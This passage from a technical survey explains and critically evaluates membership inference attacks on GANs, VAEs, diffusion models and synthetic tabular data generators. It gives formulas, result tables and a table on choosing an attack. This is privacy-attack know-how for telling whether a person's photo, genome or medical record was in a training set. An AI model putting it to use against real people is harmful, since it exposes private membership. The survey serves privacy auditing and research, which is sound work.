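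In the experiments, the search raised the AUC by between 0.04 and 0.07 on all four face generators. Some of that gain could have come from the more elaborate distance, but probably not much, because in the white-box version, which searches with gradients, scoring records by pixel difference alone lowered the AUC by at most 0.01.

### Subtracting the difficulty of a record

Some pictures are hard for any generator to reproduce, and this can hide the effect of membership. Calibration corrects for it with a reference model, which the attacker trains on similar data that doesn't overlap with the target's. The attacker finds the closest output of each model and subtracts:

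$$L_{\text{cal}}(x) = L\big(x, R(x \mid G_v)\big) - L\big(x, R(x \mid G_r)\big)$$

$R(x \mid G)$ is the closest output found for $x$, $G_v$ is the target generator and $G_r$ is the reference generator. A low value means the target comes closer to the record than the reference does, which counts as evidence of membership.

Take two invented faces, one plain and one complicated:

| Face | Membership | Distance under target | Distance under reference | Calibrated distance |
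|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expression, blank wall | Non-member | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Hat, raised hand, busy street | Member | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.35 on the ordinary distance, the attack wrongly classifies the plain face as a member and the complicated one as a non-member. The reference model also generates a close match to the plain face, but its closest match to the complicated one is farther away than the target model's. With a threshold of −0.05 on the calibrated distance, the attack classifies both faces correctly. Chen and colleagues show real faces from their attack on PGGAN for which calibration corrects both false positives and false negatives.

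Calibration can introduce errors if the reference data lacks a kind of image that is common in the target's training data. Suppose the target's training set has many women in headscarves and the reference set has almost none. A photo of a woman in a headscarf that was not in the training set might then be 0.45 from the target's nearest sample and 0.62 from the reference model's. Its calibrated distance of −0.17 would make it look like a member. This error only adds noise if members and non-members come from the same source, but it can inflate the AUC if they don't.

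### The derivation and its assumptions

Chen and colleagues also argue that subtracting the reference distance is close to the best possible attack. They adapt a proof about classifiers by Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*. The argument begins with Bayes' rule, where $\theta_v$ is the target's weights and $S_{-}$ is all the other records and their membership:

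$$\log\frac{P(m=1 \mid \theta_v, x, S_{-})}{P(m=0 \mid \theta_v, x, S_{-})} = \log\frac{P(\theta_v \mid m=1, x, S_{-})}{P(\theta_v \mid m=0, x, S_{-})} + \log\frac{P(m=1)}{P(m=0)}$$

The last term is zero when half the records are members and −2.3 when there is one member for every ten non-members. It is the same for every record, so it doesn't affect the AUC.

The next step needs a model of how training chooses the weights. Chen and colleagues assume that

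$$P(\theta \mid S) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{\text{members } j} \ell(x_j, \theta)\Big)$$

where $\ell(x, \theta)$ is the distance from $x$ to the closest output of a generator with weights $\theta$. In other words, training is more likely to end at weights that reproduce the members well. Substituting this into Bayes' rule, with equal numbers of members and non-members, gives log-odds of

$$-\ell(x, \theta_v) - \log \int e^{-\ell(x, \theta')}\, p(\theta' \mid S_{-})\, d\theta'$$

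The second term, including its minus sign, is roughly the record's usual distance under models that did not train on it. Chen and colleagues replace it with the distance under one reference model, $\ell(x, \theta_r)$. The log-odds become $\ell(x, \theta_r) - \ell(x, \theta_v)$, which is the negative of the calibrated distance.

The assumption about training is hard to defend for a GAN. In the classifier proof, $\ell$ is the loss that training minimises, but GAN training uses a discriminator and never computes the distance from a training record to its closest output. The assumption fits VAEGAN better because it trains partly on reconstruction error. VAEGAN also gained the most from calibration, although one model is weak evidence.

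Sablayrolles and colleagues divide the sum in the exponent by a temperature $T$, which describes how random training is. Chen and colleagues leave it out, in effect setting it to 1. With a single reference model, the choice of $T$ changes the probabilities but not the order of the records, so it doesn't affect the AUC. For the complicated face in the example, the estimated probability of membership is 54% at $T = 1$ and 95% at $T = 0.05$, so the formula's output can't be taken as the probability that a person was in the training set.

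Using one reference model is accurate only if all plausible models give the record about the same distance. If half of them would give a distance of 1 and half a distance of 3, the right correction is 1.57, but a single reference model gives either 1 or 3. Chen and colleagues assume that the distribution over weights has one sharp peak. Sablayrolles and colleagues say that neural networks don't have a unique best set of weights, partly because reordering a network's channels changes the weights without changing what it computes. Having many peaks is harmless if the resulting generators give each record about the same distance. Training several reference models would show whether they do, and averaging their distances would reduce the error.

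The derivation also requires the reference model to come from the same training process, run on the same other members, which an outside attacker can't arrange. For the black-box attacks on CelebA, Chen and colleagues used one PGGAN trained on Labeled Faces in the Wild, another face collection, as the reference for all four targets. A fixed gap between the two models' distances wouldn't matter, but a gap that varies from face to face would. The proof is therefore a reason to try calibration, but whether to use it depends on the experiments.

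### AUC before and after calibration

The table gives the AUCs for generators trained on 20,000 CelebA photographs, apparently with the easier person-level split.

| Target | Full black-box | Partial black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.59 → 0.68 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.59 → 0.64 |
| DCGAN | 0.51 → 0.52 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.55 → 0.55 |
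| VAEGAN | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.63 → 0.76 |

Chen and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent and put VAEGAN's white-box gain at 0.2, but their figures show a gain of 0.13 for that attack and no change in two of the twelve cases. The full black-box gains are at most 0.01. Because the AUCs are rounded to two decimals, the true gains could range from almost nothing to almost 0.02.

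A simple model helps explain why the gains differ so much. Suppose the distances under the target and the reference have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ across records. The calibrated distance then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1 - \rho)}$$

Subtraction narrows the spread only if $\rho$ is above 1/2, because below that the reference adds more noise than it removes. If the distances are also normally distributed, and membership shifts only the target's distances, PGGAN's white-box gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88. The same correlation would raise the full black-box AUC only from 0.53 to 0.56, because there is so little signal. But it would raise the partial black-box AUC from 0.57 to 0.64, and the measured value was 0.58. The target and the reference were both PGGANs, so a mismatch in architecture can't explain the gap. The faces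 used to train the reference may have been a poor match, or ten rounds of Powell's method may have left too much random error in the distances.

Calibration made a larger difference on data other than images. Chen and colleagues also trained WGAN-GP on hospital records and on logs of Instagram users' check-ins around New York. With 4,096 training records, calibration raised the full black-box AUC from 0.54 to 0.67 on the hospital data and from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.65 on the check-ins. Some people probably move around the city much more than others, which would make their logs hard for any generator to match.

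Calibration can also make an attack worse. For MedGAN, a GAN designed for patient records, it lowered the white-box AUC from 0.99 to 0.96 with 64 training records, and from 0.88 to 0.87 with 128. When a model nearly copies its training data, the distances for training records are already close to zero, and subtracting a reference distance spreads them out.

Ward and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger test. They ran nine attacks on 1,525 synthetic tables from nine kinds of generator, only one of which used differential privacy. Their calibrated attack needs no reference model. It takes the distance to the nearest synthetic record and subtracts the distance to the nearest real record in a reference set. (The formula printed in the paper adds the two distances, which appears to be a sign error.) Its average rank by AUC was 4.11 out of nine, better than the 4.93 for plain distance.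 But among the 100 runs with the most leakage, plain distance had the higher mean AUC, 0.579 against 0.570. A generator known for producing near copies of its training records accounted for 42 of those runs.

Auditors still use the uncalibrated distance. *CoRTeC* (2026) includes it among four attacks on synthetic tables made with differential privacy, and reports AUCs of about 0.49 on census data. A low AUC from this attack alone can't show that a release is safe. Differential privacy should produce a low AUC, but the attack also scored 0.50 on the check-in generator, which had no such protection and did leak.

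### Drawing more samples

Chen and colleagues found that the full black-box attack depended more on the number of samples than on how many kernel terms they included. Against the CelebA PGGAN, the calibrated attack had the following AUCs:

| Samples, $k$ | 64 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The slow growth in AUC makes sense if the attack depends on general resemblance. If faces varied in 40 independent ways, ten times as many samples would bring the nearest one only about 6% closer. An attack that depended on near copies would improve faster, because each new sample could expose another member. If near copies had produced the AUC of 0.54 at 20,000 samples, five times as many samples should have raised it to about 0.67. This PGGAN therefore probably made few near copies of its training photographs.

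van Breugel and colleagues object that an attacker often can't draw unlimited samples, because the publisher may release one synthetic dataset and nothing else. For this PGGAN, the restriction would hardly protect anyone, since going from 20,000 samples to 100,000 added only 0.01 to the AUC. For a generator that makes near copies, it matters much more. In the simulation by Ward and colleagues, 500 synthetic records contain copies of about 39% of the members, and 2,500 would contain copies of about 92%.

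## Black-box attacks that train a classifier or compare densities

The nearest generated sample is only one of the thousands an attacker may have. Other black-box attacks train a model on all of them and use its output as the membership score. The oldest is the basic black-box attack in LOGAN, by Hayes and colleagues:

1. Draw samples from the target model.
2. Train a new GAN on them, treating the samples as if they were real data.
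3. Enter each suspect record into the new GAN's discriminator.
4. Use the discriminator's output as the membership score.

The attacker needs no real data apart from the suspect records, and the target can be any kind of generator. To see what the score measures, let $p_G(x)$ be the density of the target's samples at $x$, and $p_L(x)$ the density of the new GAN's own samples. The best possible discriminator between the two outputs

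$$D(x) = \frac{p_G(x)}{p_G(x) + p_L(x)}$$

The score is therefore high for records that the target produces more often than its imitation does. The imitation probably smooths over the narrow peaks that overfitting creates, so members should score higher. The attack depends on this flaw, because a perfect imitation would give every record a score of 1/2.

Hayes and colleagues attacked DCGAN (an early convolutional GAN) and a hybrid of DCGAN and a VAE. The table gives the share of members among the top-scored records. The last column gives a rough AUC calculated from the DCGAN results, again assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread.

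| Training set | Chance | DCGAN | DCGAN with VAE | Rough AUC, DCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most photographed people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) | 12% | 63% | 63% | 0.92 |
| Random 10% of LFW | 10% | 40% | 38% | 0.81 |
| Random 10% of CIFAR-10 | 10% | 37% | 20% | 0.79 |
| Retina scans showing eye disease | 20% | 22% | not given | 0.53 |

In the first row, the members are all photographs of ten people and the non-members are photographs of everyone else. The discriminator can do well by recognising ten faces, so the 63% is weak evidence that it could identify a particular photograph.

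In one experiment, the attacker already knew 30% of the training set and 30% of the non-members, and used both to train the new GAN. The share of members found rose from 40% to 60% on the random LFW subset and from 37% to 58% on CIFAR-10. Part of this gain may come from counting the known members as found, since an attacker who knows 30% of the members and finds 37% of the rest has 56% in total. But the CIFAR-10 result would probably also have risen for that reason when the attacker knew 20% of the members and no non-members, and it did not change.

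On the retina scans, the same knowledge raised the result from 22% to 81%. The members were scans of eyes with moderate or severe disease and the non-members were scans of healthier eyes, so an attacker with labelled examples of both could score well by diagnosing the disease.

The basic attack worked best after 50,000 training steps, which used 1.6 million generated images and took about 42 minutes. An attacker with only a small published table would have to reuse the table's records to train for that many steps.

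### DOMIAS: dividing by the density of real data

LOGAN's basic attack compares the target with an imitation of itself. Van Breugel and colleagues compare it with the real population instead. Their attack, DOMIAS, needs a reference dataset of real records from the same population as the training data. The attacker fits one density model to the synthetic data and another to the reference data, and scores each record by the ratio:

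$$s(x) = \frac{p_G(x)}{p_R(x)}$$

Suppose the attacker has 10,000 synthetic patients and 10,000 real reference patients, and counts how many of each closely resemble two suspects:

| Suspect | Similar synthetic patients | Similar reference patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common condition, non-member | 300 | 310 | 0.97 |
| Rare condition, member | 12 | 3 | 4 |

An attack based on synthetic density alone ranks the first patient far above the second. The ratio reverses the order because the generator produces patients like the second four times as often as they occur in the population. The ratio also doesn't depend on units or scale, since changing hospital bills from dollars to a logarithmic scale multiplies both densities at $x$ by the same factor, which cancels.

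The ratio is most useful for rare records, but it is also least reliable for them. If the expected number of similar reference patients is 3, about 5% of reference datasets would contain none, which would make the ratio infinite. A smooth density model keeps the ratio finite but can still be badly wrong for these records. In tests by van Breugel and colleagues, a simple kernel estimate worked better than a neural density model when data was scarce, but the neural model worked better with more data.

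Calibrated GAN-Leaks has been described as a special case of DOMIAS with extremely narrow kernels. The two can still rank records differently, because calibrated GAN-Leaks subtracts distances while DOMIAS divides densities. With equal numbers of synthetic and reference records in $d$ dimensions, a nearest-neighbour estimate of the density ratio is $(r_R / r_G)^d$, where $r_G$ and $r_R$ are the distances from the tested record to the nearest synthetic and reference records. If these distances are 0.1 and 0.2 for one tested record, and 1.1 and 1.2 for another, subtraction gives both the same score. In ten dimensions, the density ratio is 1,024 for the first and 2.4 for the second.

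The main experiments used TVAE, a variational autoencoder for tables, on California housing data with eight columns. In most, the generator trained on 500 records for 2,000 epochs, and the attacker had 10,000 synthetic and 10,000 reference records. Van Breugel and colleagues plot the AUCs without listing them. DOMIAS had a higher AUC than LOGAN, the Monte Carlo attack and both versions of GAN-Leaks across the training set sizes and numbers of epochs they tried. With large training sets, the AUC of every attack fell to almost 0.5. Results were similar but noisier on a private dataset of about 40,000 heart-failure patients. DOMIAS also had the highest AUC on CelebA faces, which the attack first compressed to 128 numbers each.

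Most of the gain came from dividing by the reference density rather than from the neural density model. The method's advantage over LOGAN's basic attack and uncalibrated GAN-Leaks therefore partly reflects its access to 10,000 real records, which those attacks lacked. Calibrated GAN-Leaks also had the reference data, so beating it is better evidence for the method.

On the heart-failure data, DOMIAS was much more accurate for a small group of patients taking a particular blood-pressure drug than for the rest. Of the older attacks, only calibrated GAN-Leaks detected this group's higher risk, and most of the others made the group look safer than average.

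A moderately mismatched reference dataset still helped, as did a rough distribution based on published summary statistics, used in place of the reference data. An attacker who knows the type of generator can also choose a density model that suits it. The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) gives the example of MAMA-MIA, which attacks generators that work from summary counts of a few columns at a time.

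### Classifiers trained on generated and real records

An attacker can get the same ranking without estimating either density. The attack in *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks* trains a classifier, called the Detector, to separate generated samples from fresh real records. The score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the suspect record came from the generator. With equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier outputs

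$$f(x) = \frac{p_G(x)}{p_G(x) + p_R(x)}$$

This score rises whenever $p_G(x)/p_R(x)$ rises, so with perfect estimates it would have the same AUC as DOMIAS. In practice, training a classifier can be easier than estimating a density over thousands of columns.

The paper proves that the ideal classifier is also the best possible membership attack if the generator either draws a fresh record from the population or repeats a training record at random. The density is then

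$$p_G(x) = \beta\, p_R(x) + (1-\beta)\, p_T(x)$$

where $p_T$ is the distribution that picks a training record at random. Dividing by $p_R(x)$ gives $\beta + (1-\beta)\,p_T(x)/p_R(x)$, so ranking records by how "generated" they look also ranks them by how likely they are to be members.

The generators in the experiments did not fit the theorem's assumption. For one GAN trained on human genomes, the Detector separated generated from real genomes with 97.4% accuracy. Under the assumption, that accuracy would require about 95% of the generated genomes to be copies of training records, but the paper's check of roughly a million generated genomes found no exact copies. The Detector must have relied on something else, such as flaws common to all generated genomes. Real members don't have those flaws, so detecting them doesn't help identify members.

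The membership results were accordingly modest. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%, averaged over 11 training runs. The calibrated distance subtracts the distance to the nearest reference genome. The augmented Detector takes such distances and the DOMIAS ratio as extra inputs.

| Target and number of genetic variants | Calibrated distance | Detector | Augmented Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic GAN, 805 | 7.8% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
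| Basic GAN, 10,000 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| WGAN-GP, 805 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| WGAN-GP, 5,000 | 1.6% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| WGAN-GP, 10,000 | 2.1% | 3.3% | 6.1% |

The calibrated distance was clearly the best attack only in the first row, with an AUC of 0.66. The Detector did better with more variants or the other GAN, and adding the distances usually improved it. For the basic GAN with 805 variants, the attacker used 2,008 real genomes to attack a model trained on 3,000, which is a lot of outside data.

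On four GANs trained on CIFAR-10, the AUCs were barely above chance. The highest of 28 true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate was 2.2%. If half of the 2,000 test images were non-members, the best of 28 attacks that guessed at random would reach about 2%.

### What the non-members contributed to an AUC of 0.99

Zhang uses nearly the same method and reports AUCs above 0.99 against three diffusion models (DDPM, DDIM and FastDPM) trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA. The attacker trains an image classifier on generated images and on real images from an auxiliary dataset, with the real images standing in for non-members. The auxiliary dataset was UTKFace for the CelebA models and STL-10 for the CIFAR-10 models.

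The test non-members were different images from the same auxiliary datasets the attack had trained on, so the classifier had to separate CelebA photographs from UTKFace photographs. It could do this even if the generator had memorised nobody and had learned only CelebA's typical cropping, lighting and poses.

Zhang also ran a test with members and non-members both from CelebA. The result, apparently an AUC, was 0.545 for DDPM and 0.543 for DDIM, so most of the reported success came from the difference between the two collections.

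The experiment on sample size supports this explanation. With only 100 generated images, the attack on the CelebA DDPM already had an AUC of 0.703. A hundred images can be near copies of only a tiny fraction of CelebA's roughly 200,000 photographs, so they can't have exposed most members individually, but they can show what CelebA photographs look like in general.

Another test used photographs of bedrooms as the non-members. Zhang presents the high AUCs as evidence that the attack transfers to new data, but bedrooms are even easier to tell apart from most training images. For the same reason, the comparison with GAN-Leaks, which had an AUC below 0.6 on the original test sets, mainly shows that GAN-Leaks is worse at telling which collection an image comes from.

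LOGAN includes an early version of this attack, which trains a classifier on generated images and known non-members. Hayes and colleagues found that it did no better than guessing when LFW or CIFAR-10 was split randomly into members and non-members. Van Breugel and colleagues attribute this to weak technique and argue that the result understated the danger of attackers having outside data. They may be right about tabular data, but for images, Zhang's results of about 0.54 suggest that a stronger classifier adds little when members and non-members come from the same source.

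A test with no non-members at all is even harder to interpret. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi, 2025) proposes an attack that needs no outside data. It clusters the synthetic records and takes the most central record of each cluster. The "attack success rate" is the share of these central records that lie within a chosen distance of any training record. But if a generator had learned only the general population, its central records would also lie near training records, and equally near similar people outside the training set. Computing the same rate against held-out records would show how much of it comes from membership.

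### Shadow models for synthetic tables

A shadow-model attack measures directly how one record changes a generator's output. The attacker needs the generator's training code and a large auxiliary dataset from the same population. Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), in *ReMIA*, describe the usual procedure for one target record:

1. Draw many training sets from the auxiliary data.
2. Put the target record into half of them, in place of a random record.
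3. Train a generator on each set and produce a synthetic table from it.
4. Summarise each table as a list of numbers.
5. Train a classifier to predict from those numbers whether the target record was present.
6. Apply the classifier to the table that the publisher released.

The summaries can be averages, correlations and histograms. A later version counts how many synthetic records match the target on selected combinations of columns, such as age, occupation and district. If including the target reliably raises one of those counts, the classifier can learn this even when no synthetic record is a close copy of the target.

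Scassola and colleagues call these attacks the most sensitive available, but they need a lot of data and computation. One published test used training sets of 1,000 records and needed 75,000 records in total. The training runs are often a bigger obstacle, because each target record needs its own set of shadow models. Auditing 100 records with 500 models each takes about 50,000 runs, or nearly six years on one machine at an hour per run. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that releases a new synthetic version of billions of records every week and could not finish such an audit in time.

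*MIA-EPT* (2025) spreads the computation over many records. The attacker trains shadow generators with the target's architecture, then trains models to predict each column of a record from the other columns. An attack classifier takes the pattern of prediction errors as input, on the assumption that members have smaller errors. Because the classifier learns what members' errors look like in general, the attacker can use it to test many records. The attack still requires knowledge of the target's architecture and data from the same distribution as its training data.

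Ward and colleagues object that a publisher can defeat shadow models by keeping the generator's design secret. That is a good reason for an outsider to choose another attack, but a publisher auditing its own release knows the design, so it can still use shadow models. Relying on secrecy is also risky, since an employee could leak the design or an attacker could guess it from a short list of popular tools.

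Scassola and colleagues propose an audit, also called ReMIA, for publishers who lack the resources to train shadow models. It splits the data at random into two target groups and a shared remainder, and trains the generator twice, each time on the remainder plus one group. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the two synthetic tables. If the classifier can also identify which group a real record came from, the tables contain traces of their training records.

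This design avoids both problems with the image classifiers. The two groups come from the same source and both tables contain the generator's usual flaws, so neither source differences nor those flaws can mislead the classifier. With 10,000 records, each run can train on 8,000, of which 2,000 are targets.

A ReMIA score isn't interchangeable with an ordinary membership AUC, because evidence of each record can be present in one table and absent from the other. If the tables gave independent, normally distributed evidence, a membership AUC of 0.60 would correspond to a ReMIA score of about 0.64. Scassola and colleagues report that ReMIA is about as sensitive as the best membership attacks. They work for Aindo, a synthetic-data company, and its generator was one of those they tested.

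### Gen-LRA: adding the suspect to the reference data

Gen-LRA, the attack by Ward and colleagues, needs only the released table and a reference dataset. It asks whether adding the suspect to the reference data would make the nearby synthetic records less surprising. The attacker fits a kernel density estimate to the reference data $R$, fits another after adding the suspect $x$, and compares them at the $k$ synthetic records nearest to $x$:

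$$s(x) = \sum_{g \in S_k(x)} \Big[\log \hat{p}_{R \cup \{x\}}(g) - \log \hat{p}_R(g)\Big]$$

Suppose the reference data has 999 records. In a sparse region, the kernel centred on $x$ might be 101 times as high as the existing density estimate at a nearby synthetic record. Adding $x$ then raises the estimate there by 10%. In a crowded region, where the kernel might be only three times as high as the estimate, adding $x$ raises it by 0.2%. If the synthetic record is too far from $x$ for the kernel to reach, the estimate falls by 0.1%, because it now averages over one more record. A high score therefore requires synthetic records close to $x$ in a region where real people are rare.

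DOMIAS also tests for this pattern, but it evaluates the densities only at the suspect's position, while Gen-LRA can combine weak evidence from several neighbours. In Ward and colleagues' simulation with near-exact copies, DOMIAS and one-neighbour Gen-LRA did no better than plain distance. All three found about 40% of members without a false positive, which was nearly all the members who had a copy.

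The attacks differed more when the copies were noisy. When every synthetic record was a copy with noise as large as the natural spread of each column, Gen-LRA with ten neighbours had an AUC of about 0.81. It again found about 40% of members without a false positive, roughly twice as many as the plain distance attack and four times as many as DOMIAS. With much more noise, every attack did no better than chance.

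In a benchmark of 1,525 synthetic tables, Gen-LRA ranked first more than twice as often as any other attack, both by AUC and by TPR at fixed low FPRs. The reference set was one eighth the size of the training set, whereas the main DOMIAS experiments often used a reference set 20 times the size of the training set. The benchmark is therefore a good guide to how the attacks compare when the attacker has little outside data, but DOMIAS might do better with more.

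Ward and colleagues suggest zero as a natural threshold for Gen-LRA. This could flag many non-members, because choosing the nearest synthetic records makes positive terms more likely for members and non-members alike. A threshold set on known non-members would be safer. Ward and colleagues also let an auditor try every value of $k$ and report the strongest result, which biases the AUC upward unless the auditor chooses $k$ on separate records.

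### Which attack to choose

| Attack | Outside data needed | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| LOGAN, basic | None | The attacker can draw many samples but has no comparable real data |
| DOMIAS | Large reference dataset | The table has few columns, or the data compresses well |
| Detector | Thousands of real non-members | The data has too many columns for a density estimate |
| Zhang's classifier | Images from a similar collection | The question is which collection a model trained on |
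| Shadow models | Often many times the training set, plus the generator's code | A publisher wants to check a few unusual records and the generator trains quickly |
| MIA-EPT | Data from the same distribution, plus the architecture | The attacker has many suspects and knows the type of generator |
| Gen-LRA | Reference dataset, possibly smaller than the training set | An outsider has only the released table |
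| ReMIA | None, but the publisher must split its own data | A publisher wants to compare generators cheaply |

An attacker usually can't tell in advance which attack will work best. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* compared attacks across many generators and datasets, and no single attack was best in every case. Combining the attacks' scores, without using any known members, was safer than relying on one attack. An auditor can also combine scores, but should report each attack's own AUC as well, since averaging a strong attack with several useless ones can hide a leak.

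## White-box attacks on GANs and variational autoencoders

An attacker who has the model's files can run the networks fitted to the training records, instead of having to infer how training shaped the model from generated samples alone. In a GAN, the discriminator is the most revealing of these networks because it receives the training records directly.

### The discriminator's output as a membership score

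The white-box attack in LOGAN, by Hayes and colleagues, takes three steps:

1. Copy the target GAN's discriminator $D$.
2. Enter each suspect record $x$ and use the output $D(x)$ as its membership score.
3. Sort the records by score and label the top $n$ as members, where $n$ is the size of the training set.

The attacker trains nothing, and each record costs one pass through the network.

The attack works because the discriminator's training objective rewards high outputs on training records and low outputs on generated ones, but does not constrain outputs on unseen real records. A large enough discriminator could therefore maximize this objective by outputting 1 on the training records and 0 on everything else, which would make it a perfect membership test.

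In *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack*, Shateri, Messina and colleagues (2023) tracked a GAN's discriminator scores during training on handwritten digits. In the first epochs, the discriminator gave high scores to real digits, whether or not they were in the training set, and low scores to generated ones. By epoch 100 the generator had improved, and all three groups scored about the same. After several hundred epochs, only the training digits scored high, and unseen real digits scored as low as generated ones. A developer could detect this problem without held-out data by comparing the discriminator's scores on training and generated digits. Inspecting the generated digits would not have revealed it, because they looked realistic by then.

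Shateri and colleagues also trained GANs with three different discriminators on the same 10% of the digits. Guessing would find 10% of the members.

| Discriminator | Mean score of members minus non-members | Members found | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 0.55 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Strong | 0.15 | 54% | 0.59 |
| Mild | 0.03 | 32% | 0.35 |

With the mild discriminator, the average scores hardly differ, yet the attack finds three times as many members as guessing. The two groups' scores must differ in how they spread out, which a comparison of averages misses. The total variation distance (TV) captures any such difference. It is the largest gap, over all possible sets of scores, between the share of members and the share of non-members whose scores fall in the set. An attack that uses only the score therefore can't have a TPR that exceeds its FPR by more than TV, which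 also limits the AUC:

$$\mathrm{AUC} \leq 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})^2$$

For the mild discriminator, the limit is 0.79. It doesn't apply to an attacker who also looks at the discriminator's gradients or hidden layers.

Some GANs have several discriminators, each trained on a different part of the data. *privGAN* (2020) adapts the attack to these GANs by taking each record's highest score from any discriminator, since only one discriminator has trained on any given member. Taking the maximum also gives non-members more chances to score high by luck. If each of ten discriminators independently gave 2% of non-members a high score, about 18% of non-members would get at least one.

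### Accuracy by epoch

Hayes and colleagues ran the attack at successive epochs on three kinds of GAN. The table shows the share of members among the highest-scoring records.

| Training set | Guessing | DCGAN | DCGAN with VAE | BEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most photographed people in LFW | 12% | 80% at 100 epochs, 98% at 400 | 80% at 100 epochs, 97% at 400 | 60% at 400 epochs |
| Random 10% of LFW | 10% | 100% at 250 epochs | 100% at 250 epochs | 62% at 400 epochs |
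| Random 10% of CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100% at 400 epochs | 10–20% until about 250 epochs, 80% at 400 | 19% |

The attack still identified every training set member for two face models trained on random subsets, where the discriminator couldn't rely on recognising ten faces. The models weren't unusually overtrained either. Hayes and colleagues note that the papers introducing DCGAN and BEGAN used 2 and 1.5 times as many training updates, respectively, after adjusting for training set size.

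BEGAN looks much safer, but 62% is still a strong result when random guessing would give 10%. If the scores of members and non-members were normally distributed with equal spread, 62% would correspond to an AUC of about 0.92, and even the 19% on CIFAR-10 would correspond to about 0.63.

Dropout in the discriminator weakened the attack, as expected if the attack relies on overfitting. Its advantage over random guessing fell from 89 to 70 percentage points on the ten most photographed people, and from 52 to 23 points on the 500 most photographed. With dropout, the GAN also needed more epochs to produce plausible faces.

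The case study on retina scans is harder to interpret because the members were all scans of diseased eyes and the non-members were all scans of healthier eyes. After 350 epochs, the white-box attack found at least 95% of the members, but the discriminator may have scored the non-members low because it had never trained on anything like them. The black-box attack found only 22% of the members on the same scans, which suggests that disease severity wasn't an easy cue, although the generated scans may have lacked realistic signs of disease. Holding out some of the diseased eyes as non-members would have shown whether the white-box attack was detecting membership or disease severity.

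The harm to patients is also unclear. Membership reveals the diagnosis here, but the attacker must already have the patient's scan, which shows the disease.

### Discriminators that don't memorise

Hilprecht and colleagues ran the same attack on their own GANs, with equal numbers of members and non-members. It labeled 97.6% of records correctly on CIFAR-10, but only 51.5% on Fashion-MNIST, and it was near chance on MNIST. They say the two grayscale datasets are hard to attack because they are so simple. The results of Shateri and colleagues suggest that the discriminator matters more than the simplicity of the data. Their strongest discriminator found 60% of the members among digits.

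The attack also failed on music. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* tested it on a MuseGAN trained on half the data, where it found about 50% of the members, no better than guessing. On a second model, trained on a tenth of the data for ten times as many steps to force overfitting, the attack found 11% of the members on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

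At one checkpoint the figure was 13.4%, which would be about six standard errors above chance if the roughly 26,000 music samples were independent. But some songs supply several samples, so they aren't independent, and this checkpoint was also the best of ten. Even without correcting for either problem, 13.4% corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.55. The paper offers two explanations: limited computing power may have prevented real overfitting, or written music may be so repetitive that members and non-members look alike.

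### Who has access to the discriminator

The usual objection to this attack is that outsiders rarely have access to the discriminator. *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* raises the same objection to white-box attacks in general, since they need internal access that deployed systems don't provide.

An attacker could also get access to both networks in ways other than through research releases. Chen and colleagues mention developers who publish the whole GAN so that others can fine-tune it. Hayes and colleagues consider a data breach, or a model that a developer trains in the cloud and then compresses for use on phones, though a phone app would normally need only the generator. Taub and colleagues, who attack classifiers, list insiders, debugging interfaces and outside auditors, all of which could apply to a GAN too.

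The developer always has the discriminator during training, so Hayes and colleagues suggest using the attack to decide when to stop training, once the samples look good and while the attack's accuracy is still low. This rule is cautious if the developer plans to publish only the generator, because the discriminator can memorize much more about the training data than the generator reveals.

### Blurry samples and a discriminator that remembers

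In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Hilprecht and colleagues, the GAN made pictures so blurry that no objects were recognisable. The Monte Carlo attack, which needs generated samples close to the record being tested, was right only 51.3% of the time.

The discriminator attack, which reached 97.6%, doesn't use the generated images. A generator that produces poor samples may even make it easier for the discriminator to memorise the training data, because it gives the discriminator little competition, although the experiment didn't test this. A publisher who releases the full model because its samples look harmless could expose nearly every member of the training set, even though releasing the blurry samples and deleting the discriminator may leak very little.

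### The reconstruction attack on variational autoencoders

A VAE has no discriminator, but its encoder also takes a record as input. The reconstruction attack of Hilprecht and colleagues uses it as follows:

1. Enter the record $x$ into the encoder, which returns the mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\Sigma(x)$ of a Gaussian distribution over latent codes.
2. Draw $n$ latent codes $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from that distribution.
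3. Decode each code and measure the distance between the result and $x$.
4. Average the distances and use the negative as the membership score.

$$s_{\text{rec}}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| \mathrm{Dec}(z_i) - x \big\|, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x), \Sigma(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Dec}$ is the decoder. The average distance is close to the reconstruction error in the VAE's loss. Training reduces that error directly for every member, but reduces it for non-members only to the extent that they resemble members.

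The attack averages over many draws because the codes are random, and one unlucky draw could make a member look badly reconstructed. In early tests, 300 draws already gave good results, which makes sense because averaging over that many reduces the noise to about 6% of its single-draw size. The main experiments used 100,000 to a million draws.

The table gives the results for VAEs trained on 10% of each dataset. The rough AUC again assumes normal scores with equal spread.

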